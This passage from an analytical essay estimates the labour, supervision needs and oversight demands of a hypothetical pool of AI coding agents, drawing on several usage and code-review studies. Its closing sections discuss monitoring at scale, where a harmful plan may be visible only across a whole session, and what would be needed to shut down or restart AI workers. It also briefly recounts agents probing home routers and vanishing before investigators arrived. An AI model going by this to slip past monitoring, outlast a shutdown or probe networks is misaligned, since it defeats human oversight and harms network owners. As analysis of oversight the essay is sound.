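The assumed duty cycle of 40% is probably too high for coding agents. Chang and colleagues studied a day of real traffic from one such agent, covering 35,037 sessions, and found that the median session spent only 20% of its lifetime running the model or its tools. The duty cycle counts only time running the model, so it must be lower still. Most of the pauses lasted between one and ten minutes, but some lasted overnight. The calculation should also use total generating time divided by total open time, rather than the figure for a typical session, and sessions left open overnight have a large effect on that ratio. At 20%, the pool would have 5 million open sessions, and it could easily have more.

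The assumed sessions are also unusually long. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (2026) covers two weeks of agent traffic on one platform, with 11.7 million requests in 948,400 sessions, or about 12 requests per session. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026) reports 121 million requests in 13.9 million sessions from Microsoft 365 products, or about nine per session. If a session in the pool had 12 requests, it would contain four minutes of generation and stay open for ten minutes. The company would run 360 million sessions a day instead of 30 million, but 2.5 million would still be open at a time.

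The output of a million streams depends on the model. When Chang and colleagues ran two DeepSeek models with one request at a time, the smaller generated 51 tokens a second and the larger 21. A million streams of the larger model would answer about 1.8 billion requests a day. They might still do more useful work than a million streams of the smaller model if the larger model's answers were better.

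### What one human worker bundles together

If the invoice shop hires a programmer, it gets several things together. She can attend to only one problem at a time, so a second urgent bug has to wait or go to somebody else. She remembers on Tuesday what she learned on Monday, without anyone having to store it. She works limited hours. Her judgement is partly independent of her colleagues' because she has had different teachers and made different mistakes. She has one set of interests, including her salary and her free time. She is also responsible for what she does, and the shop can dismiss her or a court can fine her for it.

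Nobody has to specify which of these a headcount measures, because each person has all of them. Ten programmers can work on ten bugs at once, supply about 400 hours a week and give ten opinions, and each has a separate reason to object if the shop cuts their pay. AI units have these properties in different combinations:

| Unit | One line of attention | Continuous memory | Limited hours | Partly independent judgement | One set of interests | Responsibility |
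|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | No, a million at once | No, the weights don't record its work | No | Somewhat, compared with other models | Disputed | No |
| Replica | No, 200 at once | No | No | No | No | No |
| Request | Yes, for 20 seconds | No | Ends with the answer | Hardly | Unlikely | No |
| Session | Usually | For one task | Usually ends with the task | Hardly | Possibly | No |
| Persistent worker | Only if its owner allows one session at a time | Yes, as written notes | Only if its owner sets them | Hardly, if the others use the same model | Possibly | No, but its account can lead to the owner |
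| Team | No | Shared files or reports | Usually ends with the job | More, if its members use different models | Possibly | No |

The persistent worker comes closest to an employee, but some of the resemblance depends on how its owner configures it. The company could let each of its 10 million workers open ten sessions at once for 36 minutes a day. The same number of workers would do the same amount of work, but they would no longer work on one thing at a time.

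The judgement column matters when the company wants advice. If the errors of any two sessions had a correlation of 0.1, all 30 million daily sessions would be worth only ten independent judgements on a single question.

None of the units is legally responsible for harm today, and it can be hard to find a human who is. Arbel and colleagues note that an employee is normally liable for harm she causes even when her employer is liable too, so the victim can pursue both. An AI's owner may be abroad, insolvent or dead. In their story about the home network, the small agents that had probed the routers no longer existed when the FBI arrived. A headcount of AIs therefore doesn't measure how many people a court could question or punish.

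### When 24 million stream-hours equal 3 million shifts

A million streams running for 24 hours provide 24 million stream-hours a day. Dividing by eight gives 3 million working shifts, which is correct only if an hour of generation is worth as much as an hour of a person's work. Dividing the 60 million hours that sessions are open by eight gives 7.5 million shifts. At Epoch AI's conversion rate of 240,000 tokens per workday, the pool equals 18 million people.

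A better comparison starts from what the sessions get done. If v is the number of hours a person would need for the work that one stream-hour produces, then

shifts = 24 million × v ÷ 8

Each session in the pool uses 48 minutes of generation, so v is 1 when the average session does what a person would do in 48 minutes. Other assumptions give different answers:

| What a session does on average | v | Equivalent eight-hour shifts a day |
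|---|---|---|
| A 30-minute task | 0.6 | 1.9 million |
| A 48-minute task | 1 | 3 million |
| An eight-hour task, with half of all attempts successful | 5 | 15 million |
| An eight-hour task, with every attempt successful | 10 | 30 million |

The third row assumes that failed attempts do no harm and that someone can tell which attempts failed. No single value of v applies to every job. One model might do a week of translation in an hour but be unable to find out why the Auckland office's printer has stopped working.

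OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) makes a similar conversion for the company's own researchers. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour, counting eight hours as a workday. That is 24.8 hours of running time, or about one agent running around the clock for each researcher. If the running time includes waiting for tools, the agents spend less time than that generating text.

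This doesn't mean the organisation had in effect hired three more researchers for each one it already employed. OpenAI writes that people still set priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. Research and infrastructure code was among the agents' main uses, while high-level planning made up only a tiny fraction of their output. As agents take over more of the coding, the tasks left to people could become the bottleneck, and further agent-hours would then speed up research less.

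### How much human supervision the sessions need

The conversion into shifts also leaves out the time people spend helping the agents and checking their work. In the same publication, OpenAI reports that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The data cover about six months of work by the company's researchers.

OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether each task had succeeded, and left out cases with an uncertain outcome. The human times were estimates. The logs covered most of the coding agents' use. OpenAI describes its methods as preliminary. It was also studying its own products, used by people who know them unusually well, so agents in an ordinary company might need more help.

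The figure is a share of tasks, so it doesn't show how much time the researchers spent. One intervention might be a ten-second correction and another an hour of debugging. Some interventions may have been unnecessary, since a researcher can interrupt an agent that would have succeeded anyway. But the figure leaves out tasks that failed despite human help.

Even short interventions add up in a pool of this size. If each of the 30 million daily sessions needed six minutes of human supervision, the company would need 375,000 eight-hour shifts of supervision a day. At half an hour per session, it would need almost 1.9 million. If each session did only 48 minutes' worth of human work, that half hour would reduce the net daily saving from 3 million shifts to about 1.1 million.

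One person could supervise 20 two-hour sessions at once if each needed six minutes of help, or four if each needed half an hour. In practice the numbers would be lower, because several sessions may need help at the same moment and switching between them takes effort. The share of OpenAI's researchers who run four or more agents at once has been growing, though the number of agents includes subagents that their agents start.

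Human employees need supervision too, so only the extra supervision counts against the AIs. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how AI changes the amount of checking. The evidence comes from a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that each engineer's output should double within a year. Output was measured by the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague usually reviews before they are added.

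The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. Developers began using AI at different times, so the researchers could compare each one's output before and after, and adjust for changes among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. This design, called staggered difference-in-differences, helps separate the effect of AI from anything else that raised output across the company.

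Average monthly output rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The researchers' main estimate of the gain associated with AI was smaller, at 1.46 times. Total volume grew more than output per developer, and the checking didn't keep up:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests in total | 1 | 3.1 |
| People acting as reviewers | 1 | 1.5 |
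| Pull requests per reviewer | 1 | 2.0 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

(The first three rows are relative to early 2025.)

Multiplying the volume by the share with written comments suggests that people commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before. There were 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each commented on only slightly more on average. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Careful human review grew mainly because more people did reviews, and the company handled the remaining pull requests with automated checks and quick approvals.

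AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. This is only a correlation, because the changes the company labelled as AI-written may have been harder in other ways.

The reduced checking did not cause an obvious collapse in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work fell slightly, and developers weren't more likely to open bug fixes than new features shortly after merging AI-written code. He and colleagues warn that these measures can miss outages, hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The company may have been reviewing some changes more carefully than it needed to, or it may be accumulating problems that will appear later.

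The study also did not randomly assign developers to use AI, and stricter statistical methods gave smaller and less certain gains in output. It covers one company that was enthusiastic about AI, paid for unlimited use and had many new repositories, so the researchers treat the gains as an upper bound, not an industry average. The number of pull requests is a rough measure of output, but the changes grew larger over the period, so it is less likely that developers simply split their work into smaller pieces.

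The same study gives a reason to be careful with token-based headcounts. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold per developer, from $42 to $856, so a headcount based on token spending would have shown about 20 times as many AI workers per developer. Pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7 times. Some of the extra spending came from developers switching from another tool, and the newer work may have been harder.

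Evidence from more organisations is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI research code from 224 organisations. People typically reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before agentic tools were in use, so AI can't explain all of the difference between them and other contributors.

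If human checking limits how much of the work people can use, more hardware may not help much. Suppose the company requires six minutes of human checking per session and has 100,000 people who each spend eight hours a day on it. They can check 8 million sessions a day, about a quarter of what the pool produces. Doubling the number of streams would only add to the sessions waiting to be checked. AI reviewers would remove this limit, but they would take up streams too and might share the mistakes of the sessions they check.

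### Which unit answers which question

How much labour a pool supplies depends on its stream-hours and what each one achieves. The number of tasks it can handle at once is closer to the number of open sessions, including the 1.5 million waiting at any moment. If ten sessions work on each task, the better count is 250,000 teams.

As with the million conversations, the number of actors with separate goals depends on the sessions' goals, not on the hardware. In this pool it could be anything from one to 2.5 million, the number of sessions open at once.

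People who monitor AI systems need the daily totals because they have to deal with everything that happens over a day. The pool handles 50,000 new requests a second, but a harmful plan may be visible only across a whole session, and it can be hard to group requests into sessions. *SMetric* (2026) analysed traffic from a commercial coding agent whose requests carried no session identifier, so the researchers had to work out afterwards which requests belonged together. In the Microsoft data in *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads*, the coding product logs tool runs and other events instead of model calls, so its events can't simply be added to the other products' requests.

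Even with automated monitoring, people would still have to read some transcripts. If software flagged one session in a thousand, people would have 30,000 transcripts to check each day. At ten minutes each, that would take 625 eight-hour shifts.

To stop all the activity at once, the company would have to switch off 5,000 replicas, or 40,000 chips if each replica uses eight. Switching off one replica would interrupt 200 streams, but their sessions could continue on another replica. The transcripts and notes would survive on ordinary disks, so anyone with them, the weights and enough chips could restart the workers later. To stop a single persistent worker, the company would do better to close the worker's accounts and cancel its scheduled sessions than to look for the chip running it.

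| Question | What to count | In the invented pool | What else one needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much labour does it supply? | Stream-hours, adjusted for what each achieves | 24 million a day | Success rates, human time per task and the cost of supervision |
| How many tasks can it handle at once? | Open sessions, or teams if several sessions share a task | 2.5 million sessions or 250,000 teams | Duty cycle and available memory |
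| How many actors have separate goals? | Groups of sessions that share a goal | Anywhere from one to millions | How sessions behave when their goals conflict |
| How much activity needs monitoring? | Requests and sessions per day | 4.32 billion requests in 30 million sessions | Whether the logs show which requests belong together |
| What hardware must be switched off? | Replicas and the chips they run on | 5,000 replicas | Who else has the weights and enough chips to run them |
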